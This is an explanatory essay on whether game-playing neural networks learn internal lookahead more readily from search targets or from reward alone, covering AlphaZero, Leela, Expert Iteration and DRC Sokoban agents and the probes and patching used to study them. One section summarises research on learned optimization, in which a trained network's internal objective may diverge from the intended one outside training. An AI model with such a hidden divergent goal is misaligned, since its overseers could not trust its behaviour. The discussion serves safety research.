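# Learning to look ahead from search targets or from reward alone

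## Two ways to train a game-playing network, and what counts as lookahead inside it

Neural networks that play board games and puzzles mostly learn from one of two signals. Some learn to copy the output of a search program, which tries many continuations of a position before choosing a move. Others learn only from reward, the score the game gives for their actions. The first group includes DeepMind's AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero ("Leela"), a freely available chess engine that uses the same method. The best-studied agents in the second group play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets.

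Researchers have since looked inside networks of both kinds and reported that they compute future moves with no search program running. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) reported this for Leela in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, and Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) reported it for a Sokoban agent in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. "Model-free" means that the agent learns from reward, without an explicit model of the game. These two results can't show whether one kind of training leads to lookahead more readily than the other, because the networks differ in nearly everything.

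If both networks look ahead, or if one does it better, the training signal is only one possible explanation, because the networks also differ in game, architecture and amount of computation. Leela plays chess against an opponent, while the Sokoban agent solves a single-player puzzle, here on an 8-by-8 grid. Leela's network is a transformer, the architecture behind language models, with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. The Sokoban agent is a recurrent network with three layers that runs three times before each action and carries a memory from one action to the next. It learned from 250 million steps of its own play, while Leela learned from games in which a search program chose the moves.

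### The vocabulary, and the two routes

A policy network takes a position and returns a probability for each legal move, such as 60% for a knight move, 25% for a pawn push, and the remaining 15% spread over the other moves. A value network takes the same position and predicts the final result. On AlphaZero's scale, where a loss is −1 and a win is +1, an output of 0.8 means the position looks very good for the side to move. AlphaZero, Leela and the Sokoban agents all get both predictions from a single network with two outputs.

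A forward pass is one run of the network from the input board to the output move probabilities, in which each layer transforms the numbers (the activations) it receives from the layer before. Leela's policy network can play by itself using one forward pass per move, and Jenner and colleagues report that it reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess this way.

Tree search, by contrast, is an ordinary program. It plays out possible sequences of moves from the current position, scores the positions it reaches, and passes the scores back to the first move. AlphaZero uses a version called Monte Carlo tree search, which visits better-looking moves more often.

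Reward is a number the game returns, such as +1 for a win. Gradient descent trains the network by shifting every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error on the current examples. If the training target for a move is 70% and the network gave it 20%, the updated network will give it slightly more than 20%.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, trained AlphaZero by the first route. The program plays against itself and picks every move by tree search, with the current network as a guide. For each position it keeps the share of search visits that each move received. A move that looked poor at first glance but held up under search can end up with most of the visits. Gradient descent then pulls the policy's probabilities toward those shares and the value output toward the actual result of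 the game, and the improved network guides the next searches. So this route uses reward as well, through the value output. The difference is that the policy gets a worked-out answer for every position. (The Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied stands at one remove from this, since it learned from searches that an earlier network had guided.)

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, used the second method, training a recurrent network called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) from reward alone. Gradient descent makes an action more probable if the rewards that followed it exceeded the value output's prediction, and less probable if they fell short. No program tries out continuations at any stage, and the network is never shown the right move. If an early push makes a puzzle unsolvable, the only sign of the mistake may be that a later reward never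 arrives.

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) presents a method for training a network to copy a search program in the board game Hex. In the paper's account, the search discovers plans and the network only has to generalise them, whereas a network trained from reward alone must do both. This is the basic reason to suspect that learning from search targets is easier. Anthony, Tian and Barber also assumed that the reward-trained networks of the time chose moves "with no lookahead", which was reasonable in 2017 but is hard to maintain as a general rule after the Sokoban work. The argument for search targets also has a gap, because the target contains the search's answer but not the steps that led to it, so a network can match the answer using any computation that produces it.

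### Heuristic, lookahead, search

One of the puzzles in the chess study makes the alternatives concrete. White has a single winning move, knight to g6, where a black pawn can take the knight. Taking it is Black's only reply. White's rook then slides from d4 to h4 and gives mate. (Jenner and colleagues count each side's turn as one move, so the rook move is the third.)

A heuristic is a rule that maps features of the current position to a move without representing any later move. The rule "keep pieces off squares that a pawn attacks" is a heuristic, and here it rules out the winning move, knight to g6. A better heuristic could find that move. After enough similar sacrifices in training, a network might have learned something like "if the enemy king is short of squares and a rook can reach the edge of the board, give up the knight". That rule would lead the network to play knight to g6 without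 representing the pawn capture or a rook on h4.

Lookahead means computing a move by representing later moves, or their consequences, along at least one line of play. If a network looks ahead in this puzzle, its activations represent the rook arriving on h4, and it gives the knight move a high probability partly because of that representation.

Search is lookahead that compares several lines and chooses among them. To search, the network would also have to represent what follows from some quieter first move, rate the two outcomes, and prefer the knight move because it leads to mate. Jenner and colleagues say that they tested for a single line, not for comparison between lines. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later reported signs that the same network considers alternative lines. Lookahead or search is "internal" when the network's own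 activations carry it out, without an external program.

All three computations can output the same move, so watching a network play does not settle which one it uses. Guez and colleagues nevertheless judged planning by behaviour, testing whether an agent copes with new layouts, learns from little data and improves with extra thinking time. They asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that has learned from examples to emulate a planner almost perfectly. It's a fair question, but a behavioural standard is a poor way to compare the two routes. A network trained to copy a search would get credit for acting like one, whatever it computes inside, so the first route would start with an advantage by definition.

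Bush and colleagues instead set conditions on the agent's internal computation. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. Forming plans and acting on them is enough to count as lookahead. When evaluation makes the agent drop one route for another, the process comes close to search.

### Probes and activation patching

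Applying definitions like these requires some way to read activations and some way to test what they do.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a fact about a position from a network's activations. To train one, the experimenter runs the network on thousands of positions, records the activations, and labels each position with that fact, such as the square where the third move of the best line lands. If the probe predicts the labels accurately on new positions, the activations contain that information in a form that a simple function can extract.

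A probe might compute the answer itself. To guard against this, Bush and colleagues used tiny probes (the smaller kind had 160 parameters) and compared them with probes that received the raw board instead of activations. Jenner and colleagues trained the same probe on a copy of Leela with random weights, and it reached 15% accuracy, compared with 92% on the trained network.

Even a probe that beats these baselines shows only that the information is present in the activations, which also contain much that never affects the output. A network that plays the knight sacrifice by a rule could still contain, as a by-product, some information about where a rook would be strong, and a probe could read h4 from it even if the choice of move never depended on it. In Leela, Cruz found that probes recover information about the opponent's replies in cases where the causal tests give no conclusive sign that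 the replies influence the chosen move.

The main causal test is activation patching. The experimenter runs the network on a "corrupted" position, which differs from the original in a small detail such as one added or missing piece, and saves the activations. The experimenter then runs the network on the original position, replaces the activations at one chosen place with the saved ones, and lets the rest of the pass continue. If the probability of the right move falls sharply, that place held something the output depended on. Leela suits this test well because it keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so one can patch a single square in a single layer. In the knight puzzle, the important square is h4, which the rook has yet to reach. Patching it in the middle layers makes the network less likely to choose the knight move.

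The corrupted position should differ only slightly from the original, because a large difference changes most of the activations and the experiment can't isolate lookahead. Jenner and colleagues generated many small changes and kept those that had a large effect on Leela's preferred move but a small effect on a weaker network's output. They reasoned that shallow heuristics would mostly miss a detail that matters only a few moves later. A negative result is weak evidence, since patching one component at a time can miss an effect that is spread over many.

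In Sokoban, Bush and colleagues intervened more directly. They trained a probe to find the direction in the agent's activation space for "no box will leave this square again". They then added that direction to the agent's activations along a short route and checked whether the agent pushed the box the long way round. As a control, they did the same with randomly initialised probes.

A network can also play the wrong move when its lookahead is working, so a wrong answer is poor evidence that lookahead is missing. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found puzzles in which Leela's lookahead runs as usual and raises the probability of the right move, but the last layers still rank a safer move first.

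### "Can produce" and "produces more easily"

Two claims about these training routes are easily confused. The weaker is that a route can produce internal lookahead, which one well-studied network is enough to show. For training on search targets, Jenner and colleagues call their finding an existence proof. There is also an existence proof for training on reward alone. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found a representation that predicts the agent's actions about 50 steps ahead and causally affects them. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced part of the mechanism in the network's weights.

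The stronger claim is that one route produces lookahead more easily, meaning with less data, with less compute, or from more of the possible random starting weights. Testing this requires a comparison, ideally of one architecture on one game under both signals, with an agreed test for when lookahead has appeared. Showing only that a route can produce lookahead isn't evidence for or against the claim.

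Architecture can greatly affect how fast a network learns, even when the training signal stays the same. Guez and colleagues used reward to train two networks on Sokoban. After 20 million steps, their DRC network solved 80% of test levels, while a ResNet, a standard convolutional network without recurrence, solved 14%. After a billion steps, the figures were 99% and 96%. These solve rates do not measure lookahead.

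The measures of ease may also conflict, because search targets take a lot of computation to make. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's TPU chips to generate games and 64 to train the networks on them. Anthony and colleagues report that their method spends most of its running time creating the dataset of search moves. So a search-trained network might need fewer positions than a reward-trained one but far more computation.

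The evidence is broader for the Sokoban networks than for Leela. The 2025 study by Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kind of plan representation in four more Sokoban networks trained from other random seeds, while the causal work on Leela by Jenner, Cruz and Sandmann concerns one network. Bush and colleagues also saved their agent after every million steps for the first 50 million and probed each copy to follow the plans as they emerged, whereas Jenner and colleagues studied a finished network.

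### Why students of learned optimization care

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) considered whether training could produce a network that itself runs an optimization process. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. Lookahead along a single line of moves does not meet this definition. They worry that, because training selects a network by its outputs on the training data, the network's internal objective may match the intended one on that data but differ from it elsewhere. For example, an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door was red might head for anything red in a new maze.

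Whether such a network ever arises depends partly on what they call reachability. Gradient descent moves in small steps, and roughly speaking, each step has to improve performance. An internal search could be the best solution and still never emerge if half-built versions of it play no better than the heuristics the network already has. The training signal affects which half-built versions improve performance, so the choice of training route can affect whether search emerges.

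Hubinger and colleagues thought that a network trained on reward alone, if it could learn to play chess well, would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. They also suggested that a hard-coded tree search around the network might make internal search less useful, because the program already searches. Leela has internal lookahead even though it follows AlphaZero's recipe, which includes such a hard-coded search. The likely explanation is that the second argument fits a network that only assists a search. AlphaZero's policy output must also predict, in one forward pass, where the search will put its visits, and looking ahead would help with that.

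## 2016–2017: Networks trained to copy tree search

DeepMind used reward to train part of AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional Go player on a full-sized board. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, began with 30 million positions from an online Go server and trained a 13-layer policy network to predict the human player's move. On new positions it got 57% of them right. They then continued training by policy gradient, a method that makes moves more probable after a win and less probable after a loss. The network played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, and each move changed its weights ρ in proportion to

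z · ∂ log p(a | s) / ∂ρ

Here s is the position, a is the move the network played, and p(a | s) is the probability it gave that move. The derivative is the direction in weight space that makes the move more probable. z is +1 if the player who made the move won the game and −1 if that player lost. A game of Go lasts about 150 moves, and a win makes all of the winner's moves more probable, including the blunders. Only averaging over many games separates the good moves from the bad.

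Training on reward worked, so failure was not why researchers later changed the training signal. The reward-trained network won more than 80% of its games against the human-trained network it had started from. Without using any search, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, a strong Go program that ran 100,000 simulations per move.

AlphaGo showed one weakness of policy gradient. Its tree search used a policy network to decide which moves to examine first, and the network trained on human games worked better for this than the stronger network trained on reward. Silver and colleagues presumed this was because humans pick a varied set of promising moves, whereas reward training optimizes for the single best move. AlphaGo also used the search results only to choose its next move, not to train the policy network.

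In 2017 two groups independently trained networks to copy the results of tree search. Anthony and colleagues called their method Expert Iteration and applied it to Hex. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, built AlphaGo Zero, the direct predecessor of AlphaZero. Their reasons overlapped. The AlphaGo team had already written that training on human moves provides immediate feedback and high-quality gradients, but human games are limited in number and may cap the strength of a network that copies them. A search guided by a network usually finds better moves than the network does alone, so it can supply the same kind of target without that cap. Anthony and colleagues added that reinforcement learning often converges slowly and can get stuck in local minima, while a search can find strong lines far from what the current policy would play.

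In 2014, Guo and colleagues had already trained networks to copy the moves of a Monte Carlo tree search in Atari games. Even with 800,000 moves to learn from, their network performed much worse than the search. The search also never used the network, so it did not improve as the network learned.

### One training cycle

Expert Iteration pairs a slow, strong tree search, the "expert", with a fast policy network, the "apprentice". The current apprentice plays against itself to produce positions. The expert searches each position, and a new apprentice trains on its recommendations. The new apprentice then guides the next round of search, which makes the expert stronger. In AlphaGo Zero, the search also picks the moves in the self-play games.

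For every legal move a in a position s of its search tree, AlphaGo Zero stores three numbers. P(s, a) is the prior, the probability that the policy output gave the move. N(s, a) is the visit count, the number of simulations that have gone through the move. Q(s, a) is the average evaluation of the positions those simulations reached, from the point of view of the player making the move. Each simulation starts at the current position and repeatedly selects the move with the highest value of

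Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

where N(s) is the total number of visits to all moves from s, and the constant c sets how much the search explores. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far. The second favours moves with a high prior and few visits, and it shrinks as visits to the move accumulate.

Suppose c is 1 and the search has run 100 simulations. Move A has a prior of 60%, 80 visits and an average evaluation of 0.10, so it scores 0.10 + 0.6 × 10/81, or about 0.17. Move B has a prior of 5%, four visits and an average evaluation of 0.30, so it scores 0.30 + 0.05 × 10/5 = 0.40. The next simulation goes to B. If B's average stays that high, B will end with most of the visits even though the network gave it a prior of only 5%.

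A simulation ends when it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. The program adds the position (the expansion step) and runs the network on it once. The policy output gives the priors for the new position's moves, and the value output v is its evaluation. Each new move's visit count starts at zero. In the backup step, the program retraces the path to the root, adding one to the visit count of each move along it and averaging v into each move's Q. AlphaGo had also evaluated new positions with rollouts, which are fast games played from a position to the end. AlphaGo Zero used only the network.

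After 1,600 simulations (800 in AlphaZero), the visit counts at the root become a probability for each move:

π(a) = N(a)^(1/τ) / Σ_b N(b)^(1/τ)

The sum in the denominator runs over all legal moves b, and τ is a "temperature". At τ = 1, π is each move's share of the visits. As τ approaches zero, all the probability goes to the most visited move. AlphaGo Zero used τ = 1 for the first 30 moves of each self-play game, to get a variety of positions, and then played the most visited move. It also mixed random noise into the root priors, with a weight of 25%, so that any legal move might get a visit. Without the noise, the search could keep missing a good move that the network gave almost no probability, and then the target would never correct the network's mistake.

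When the game ends, each of its positions has a visit distribution π and a final result z. The network, with weights θ, outputs move probabilities p and a value v, and gradient descent reduces the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σₐ πₐ log pₐ + λ‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the predicted result, with a draw counting as 0 in AlphaZero. The second is the cross-entropy between the search's distribution and the network's. For example, if three moves got 80%, 15% and 5% of the visits and the network gave them 10%, 60% and 30%, this term is about 1.98. Its minimum is about 0.61, reached when the network's probabilities equal the visit shares. The last term is the sum of the squared weights times a constant λ (0.0001 in AlphaGo Zero), which discourages overfitting.

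The updated network then guides new games. In AlphaGo Zero, a new network generated games only after winning more than 55% of 400 games against the best network so far. For AlphaZero, Silver and colleagues dropped this check and updated one network continually. The chess version learned from 44 million games.

Silver and colleagues' AlphaGo Zero paper describes the search as a policy improvement step and the training as a projection of the improved policy onto what the network can represent. The search can run the network up to 1,600 times to produce π, whereas the trained network has only one forward pass, so this projection might favour internal lookahead.

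### Copying a move or copying a distribution

Anthony and colleagues used 9-by-9 Hex, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones and each tries to connect two opposite edges. Before running the full cycle, they tested how well a network could copy a fixed teacher, a Monte Carlo tree search that ran 10,000 simulations per move with random rollouts and no neural network.

They trained one network on the teacher's chosen move and another on the full visit distribution, each on 100,000 positions. The networks were almost equally good at predicting the teacher's move, with errors of 47.0% for the chosen-move network and 47.7% for the visit-distribution network. But the second network was 50±13 Elo stronger. (On the Elo scale, a 50-point lead means winning about 57% of games, and a 200-point lead about 75%.)

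Anthony and colleagues' explanation is that a visit distribution reflects how much each choice matters. If the search splits its 10,000 visits 5,100 to 4,900 between two good moves, the chosen-move target treats the second as no better than the worst move on the board, whereas the visit target gives the two nearly equal probabilities. The network is then penalized little for confusing them, so it can be more accurate in positions where a mistake matters more. Visit targets also suit a network that will guide later searches, which need sensible priors for moves that the current expert rejects. The reward-trained AlphaGo network had done less well at guiding search.

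The network that matched the search's choices slightly less often was the better player, so the match rate can be a misleading measure of what a network has learned from a search.

Anthony and colleagues then had the visit-trained network itself generate three more batches of 100,000 positions, which they labelled with the teacher's search. This added 120 Elo, and the final network won 87 of 162 games against its teacher, so one forward pass was about as strong as 10,000 simulations. The teacher was weak, however, which makes this result less impressive. When the network guided the same search, the combination won 97% of games against the search alone, while doubling the number of simulations in the unguided search won only 56%.

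In the full cycle the expert improved as well. Apprentice networks from late in training, playing without search, comfortably beat earlier experts, which combined a network with tree search.

### Expert Iteration against REINFORCE

The same paper contains an early direct comparison of the two training methods. Anthony and colleagues trained networks with the same architecture to play 9-by-9 Hex, some by Expert Iteration and others by REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm AlphaGo had used. All started from the network that had matched its teacher. The batch version of Expert Iteration ran for three rounds, with 243,000 newly searched moves in each. Two online versions updated the network more often, one training on the most recent 243,000 moves and the other on all moves collected so far.

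The published curves plot the networks' Elo ratings against the number of neural network evaluations, averaged over five runs with 90% confidence intervals. Expert Iteration produced stronger networks faster, improved in every round and varied little between runs. Anthony and colleagues attribute this stability to the search, which considers several replies to each move and so keeps the policy from overfitting to its current opponent. The online versions clearly beat the batch version, and keeping all the data seemed slightly better than keeping only the recent moves.

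This is good evidence that search targets can improve a Hex network faster than this form of policy gradient, but weaker evidence about reward training in general. Both methods started from a network that had already learned from 400,000 searched positions, so the REINFORCE networks were never trained on reward alone. The experiment also left out value networks to keep the architectures identical, so REINFORCE had no learned prediction to subtract from the result of each game. Subtracting one is a standard way to make the updates less noisy, and the later Sokoban agents did this.

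Measuring time in network evaluations fairly counts each evaluation made during Expert Iteration's search, but it leaves out the random rollouts. Anthony and colleagues report that adding the network made their search about half as fast, so a large part of the search time may not be counted. Expert Iteration's advantage might be smaller in wall-clock time.

The experiment kept the game and architecture fixed but did not test for lookahead, so the extra Elo could have come from better heuristics.

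### AlphaGo Zero without its search

AlphaGo Zero provides a first, rough measure of how much of a search the network learns. After training the program for 40 days, Silver and colleagues entered it in a tournament at five seconds per move, along with a player that simply chose the network's most probable move.

| Player | Search during play | Elo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGo Zero, network only | no | 3,055 |
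| AlphaGo Fan (beat the European champion, 2015) | yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol, 2016) | yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Zero | yes | 5,185 |

Using one pass per move and no search, AlphaGo Zero's network was rated within 100 Elo points of AlphaGo Fan, which ran its search on 176 graphics processors. But it was rated 2,130 points below AlphaGo Zero with search, so it would almost never win a game against the full system.

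The two ratings don't measure what fraction of the search the network absorbed. The search uses the network's priors and evaluations, so it improves when the network does, and the network can learn a great deal from the search and still be rated below it. Some of the 3,055 points may also come from knowledge that doesn't involve looking ahead, such as familiar corner patterns.

### Policy Gradient Search: Expert Iteration without a tree

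*Policy Gradient Search* (Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues, 2019) tested whether Expert Iteration needs a tree search to produce its training targets, by keeping the method and removing the tree. The practical aim was to plan in problems with so many possible continuations that a search rarely visits the same position twice, which makes stored visit counts useless.

Their method makes a temporary copy of the policy network and adapts it to the situation at hand. Each simulation chooses its first move by AlphaGo Zero's selection rule and samples all later moves from the copy. When the simulation stops, the value network evaluates the final position, and the copy's weights θ change by

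α · V · Σᵢ ∇ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

where V is that evaluation, α is a learning rate, and the sum runs over the moves aᵢ and positions sᵢ of the simulation. This is REINFORCE, with an estimate in place of the final result. To save computation, only the last part of the copy, its policy output, changes. The visit shares of the first moves then become the training target for the main network, as in AlphaZero.

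With 800 simulations per move in Hex, Policy Gradient Search was on average about 65 Elo stronger than plain Monte Carlo search, which never adapts its simulations, and about 20 Elo weaker than tree search. Anthony and colleagues tested the searches with networks from several stages of training, so their results also show how much each search adds to a given network. The ratings below are for 9-by-9 Hex. At each stage, the network alone is set to zero, and the search ratings have errors of roughly ±30.

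| Stage of training | Plain Monte Carlo search | Policy Gradient Search | Tree search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Round 10 of 450 | 335 | 466 | 481 |
| Round 230 of 450 | 153 | 198 | 244 |
| Round 450 of 450 | 125 | 166 | 171 |

The benefit of tree search fell from 481 points to 171. This may be partly because the network gradually learned to find moves that had required search. Strong players also have less room to improve on the small 9-by-9 Hex board. In addition, the tournaments used every legal opening move, and many openings nearly decide the game, which reduces the differences between players.

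The three methods ranked in the same order as teachers within Expert Iteration. Tree search produced the networks that played best without search, followed by Policy Gradient Search and then plain Monte Carlo search. The differences grew during training because a better teacher produced a better student, which improved the teacher again. Policy Gradient Search ran with a poorly chosen learning rate, so its true performance may be closer to that of tree search. The tree was useful but not essential, since the agent trained with Policy Gradient Search still beat MoHex 2.0, the strongest open-source Hex program, by 375 games to 273.

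This result complicates the contrast between search targets and reward, because Policy Gradient Search uses a reward-style update inside its planning, while the main network still learns by copying what the planning produces. This suggests that the benefit comes from improving the answer for a particular position before training the network on it. However, the 2019 experiments did not include a network trained purely on reward. For that comparison, Anthony and colleagues refer to the 2017 result.

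### Playing strength and the computation behind it

These papers showed that networks trained on search targets improved quickly and played well, but none examined the networks' activations. Silver and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero's raw network as playing "without using any lookahead". That is correct in the sense that no search program ran, but nobody had checked what the network's layers computed.

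Human Go players learn early to read "ladders", forced sequences in which one player repeatedly threatens to capture a group of stones and the other repeatedly escapes, sometimes across the whole board. AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training, which surprised its developers. The delay is suggestive because a network without lookahead should struggle with long forced sequences. But it was observed in the complete program, including the search, so it doesn't show whether the network eventually worked ladders out move by move or learned to recognise the ones that succeed.

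Later work gives a reason to be cautious about inferring lookahead from good play. In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023), Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues trained AlphaZero on small solved games, including tic-tac-toe, where they could check the network's output on every legal position. The program played tic-tac-toe perfectly, yet many of its value predictions were badly wrong, especially for positions it had rarely or never visited in training. In some positions the policy picked the winning move while the value output predicted a loss. AlphaZero's training loss permits this because it scores the two outputs separately and has no term that makes them agree. If the network had found the winning move by working out that it wins, the value output would probably have predicted a win too. The contradictions show that a network can learn which move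 the search chooses without learning why the move is good, though results from such small games don't rule out lookahead in a larger network.

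## 2018–2019: A Sokoban network trained only on reward

Most of what researchers know about lookahead in networks trained without search targets comes from Sokoban. The player moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right. Moving into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond it is free. The levels in this research have four boxes and four targets on a 10-by-10 grid with walls around the edge. The player solves a level by getting every box onto a target.

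The player can't pull a box, so many mistakes are permanent. A box in a corner never comes out. A box against a long wall can only slide along it, and if no target lies along that wall, the player has already lost the level but can keep moving for another hundred steps. Order matters because a box that reaches its target early may block a corridor that the other boxes need. A player who judges each push by its immediate result will lose many levels.

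Bush and colleagues note that Sokoban in general is PSPACE-complete. No known algorithm for such problems stays fast as they grow. Levels of this size are much easier, and Taufeeque and colleagues solved them with A*, a standard search program, taking between a few seconds and 15 minutes on each.

### Building the planner into the network

Weber, Racanière and colleagues (2017), in *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, expected internal simulation to help artificial agents in Sokoban, because human players have to plan ahead. Their results fitted this view. An ordinary convolutional network trained on reward solved less than 60% of levels after a billion steps, and a larger version solved 70%. Their agent, I2A, also learned from reward but included a second network that predicted the next screen. Before acting, I2A used this network to simulate five steps for each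 possible action. It solved 85% of levels.

Guez, Weber and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Search with MCTSnets*, went further and built the structure of Monte Carlo tree search into the network. MCTSnet grows a tree of future positions and stores a learned vector of 128 numbers for each one, instead of the visit counts and average evaluations that AlphaGo Zero's search stores. One small network chooses which branch to follow. When a simulation reaches a new position, a second network turns that position into a vector, and a third updates the vectors on the path back to the root. After the last simulation, a fourth network reads the root's vector and outputs the move probabilities. Gradient descent trains all four, so MCTSnet learns where to search and what to store, but its designers built in the search itself. They also gave it the true rules of the game for computing each next position.

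With 25 simulations per move, MCTSnet solved 84% of levels. Ordinary tree search with the same number of simulations solved about 30% with a learned value network, and about 65% when it also used a learned policy. As a control, the researchers gave the same architecture sham rules under which no move changes anything. The control network had as many parameters and could do as much computation, but it did worse, so MCTSnet was using information from the positions it simulated.

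MCTSnet, however, learned to predict the moves of a separate tree search rather than learning from reward. The search ran about 2,000 simulations per move on 250,000 levels, for a total of roughly 16 million positions and 30 billion simulations, and solved only about 92% of the levels.

### The DRC network

In 2019, several of the same DeepMind researchers tried the opposite. For DRC, Guez and colleagues left out the tree, the rules and the teacher, and used only general-purpose parts. The main one is the ConvLSTM. An LSTM is a recurrent unit with a memory that it partly keeps and partly overwrites at each step. In a ConvLSTM the memory is a grid, here with 32 numbers for each of the 10-by-10 squares, and each square's update depends on that square and its eight neighbours:

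c′ = f ⊙ c + i ⊙ u

h = o ⊙ tanh(c′)

Here c is the old memory, c′ the new memory, u the proposed new content and h the layer's output. The symbol ⊙ means multiplication of matching entries. The layer computes the gates f, i and o from its inputs, and each gate value lies between 0 and 1. Where f is near 1 and i is near 0, the memory barely changes.

DRC(D, N) stacks D of these layers and runs the whole stack N times before each action. Each run is a "tick". For the standard version, DRC(3,3), the memory s changes between one action and the next by

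s_t = F(F(F(s_{t−1}, x_t), x_t), x_t)

where F is one run of the three-layer stack and x_t is the encoded screen. All three ticks use the same weights, and the top layer's output feeds into the bottom layer at the next tick. The network therefore applies nine layers in sequence before each action. Each layer passes information one square further, so nine layers can carry it almost across the board. A shortcut also sends every square the average and maximum of each layer's output over the whole board. Because the memory persists between actions, the network could in principle spread the work of planning over many moves.

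The network's parts are general-purpose, but their layout suits Sokoban because the memory has a place for each square and a push affects only neighbouring squares. When Guez and colleagues replaced the grid-shaped memory with a flat one, the network solved far fewer levels.

### How a reward reaches the weights

DRC learns by an actor-critic method, where the actor is the policy output and the critic is the value output. The critic predicts the return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less. For each action, training changes the weights θ in proportion to

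(g_t − v_t) · ∂ log π(a_t) / ∂θ

where π(a_t) is the probability the network gave the action, g_t is the return that followed and v_t is the critic's prediction. This is the AlphaGo update with g_t − v_t in place of the win or loss.

Suppose a push leads to a box reaching a target ten steps later, which earns a reward of 1. Each step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.97, so it counts for about 0.74 at the time of the push. If the critic predicted a return of 2.0 and the full return is 2.5, the update makes the push more probable. If the full return is only 1.5, the update makes the push less probable, even though the box reached its target.

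The agent trains on segments of 20 steps, using the critic's prediction at the end of each segment in place of all later rewards. A reward that comes 50 steps after a push therefore affects the training signal for that push in stages. It first raises the critic's predictions for positions shortly before the reward, and these raise the predictions for earlier positions. Until the critic predicts less reward for unsolvable levels than for solvable ones, a push that makes a level unsolvable may receive much the same training signal as a harmless one.

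Within a segment, the gradient runs backwards from the action probability through the output layers and the nine ConvLSTM layers, then through the memory into earlier steps. A reward can therefore change what the network learns to store several moves before the action that earned it. The update doesn't specify what the network should store, so training strengthens any stored information that leads to better actions, including a representation of a future push if that helps.

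### Payment for each box

Guez and colleagues used these rewards, with a limit of 120 steps per level:

| Event | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| Solving the level | +10 |
| Pushing a box onto a target | +1 |
| Pushing a box off a target | −1 |
| Each step | −0.01 |

They took the scheme from Weber and colleagues, who used a step penalty of −0.1. Taufeeque and colleagues used the same penalty when they replicated the work. Weber and colleagues added the box rewards because random play almost never solves a level, so an agent rewarded only for complete solutions would have almost nothing to learn from. The penalty for pushing a box off a target stops the agent from collecting the same point repeatedly.

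An agent trained only on reward therefore still gets feedback before the end of a level. An agent that can bring one box to a target earns more than one that can't, and it can improve from there to two boxes and then three. This eases Hubinger and colleagues' worry about partly developed searches that don't yet improve play, because working out a route for a single box earns reward even when the agent can't yet coordinate all four.

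The box rewards help the agent, but they don't indicate which box to move first and can even favour the wrong move. A reward of 10 that arrives 50 steps later counts for only about 2.2 now, so an immediate point for a badly chosen box still matters. Taufeeque and colleagues found signs of this in their trained DRC. In levels that it solved only when given extra internal steps at the start, it placed the first box about four steps too early without them.

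The variety of levels probably helped as well. Guez and colleagues found that networks trained on only 1,000 levels solved a smaller share of their training levels than networks trained on larger sets did. They attribute this to a natural curriculum in large sets, where success on easier levels prepares the network for harder ones.

None of the 2019 experiments tested the network without the box rewards, so it is unknown how much those rewards contributed. The closest evidence comes from another of the paper's tasks, a 32-by-32 maze of obstacles where the agent gets +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for hitting an obstacle, and a small penalty per step. DRC solved 99% of these mazes after 10 million steps, with no reward for partial progress. But an agent is much more likely to reach a goal by accident than to place four boxes by accident, so this result may not hold for Sokoban.

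### Solve rates

Guez and colleagues trained DRC on 900,000 Sokoban levels and compared it with other reward-trained networks on new levels. Three of those networks, I2A, ATreeC and a Value Iteration Network, had planning built into their structure. ATreeC arranges its layers like a search tree, and the Value Iteration Network repeatedly updates the value of each square from the squares around it.

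| Network | Built-in planning | Solved after 20 million steps | Solved after 1 billion steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DRC(3,3) | no | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet | no | 14% | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network | no | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | yes | 21% | 84% |
| LSTM with flat memory | no | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | yes | 1% | 57% |
| Value Iteration Network | yes | 12% | 56% |

All three networks with built-in planning performed worse than the plain convolutional network. The plain network had solved less than 60% of levels in 2017, but that version had only three convolutional layers, fewer than the 2019 version. A planner may have seemed necessary largely because the baseline was shallow, although the training algorithm had also changed.

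The table is weaker evidence that planning structure hurts performance. The Value Iteration Network had about 63,000 parameters, while DRC had more than a million. I2A had reached 90% in its original tests. In the maze task, where its structure fits the problem, the Value Iteration Network led early in training, solving 80% of mazes after a million steps compared with 30% for DRC.

Taufeeque and colleagues retrained the two best networks and got almost the same results, with 99.2% for DRC and 95.4% for the ResNet. They also found that the 2019 paper overstates the difference in size between the two networks. It lists 52.6 million parameters for the ResNet and 2.0 million for DRC, but the retrained networks have 3.1 million and 1.3 million. The original researchers confirmed that some of the published counts were typos.

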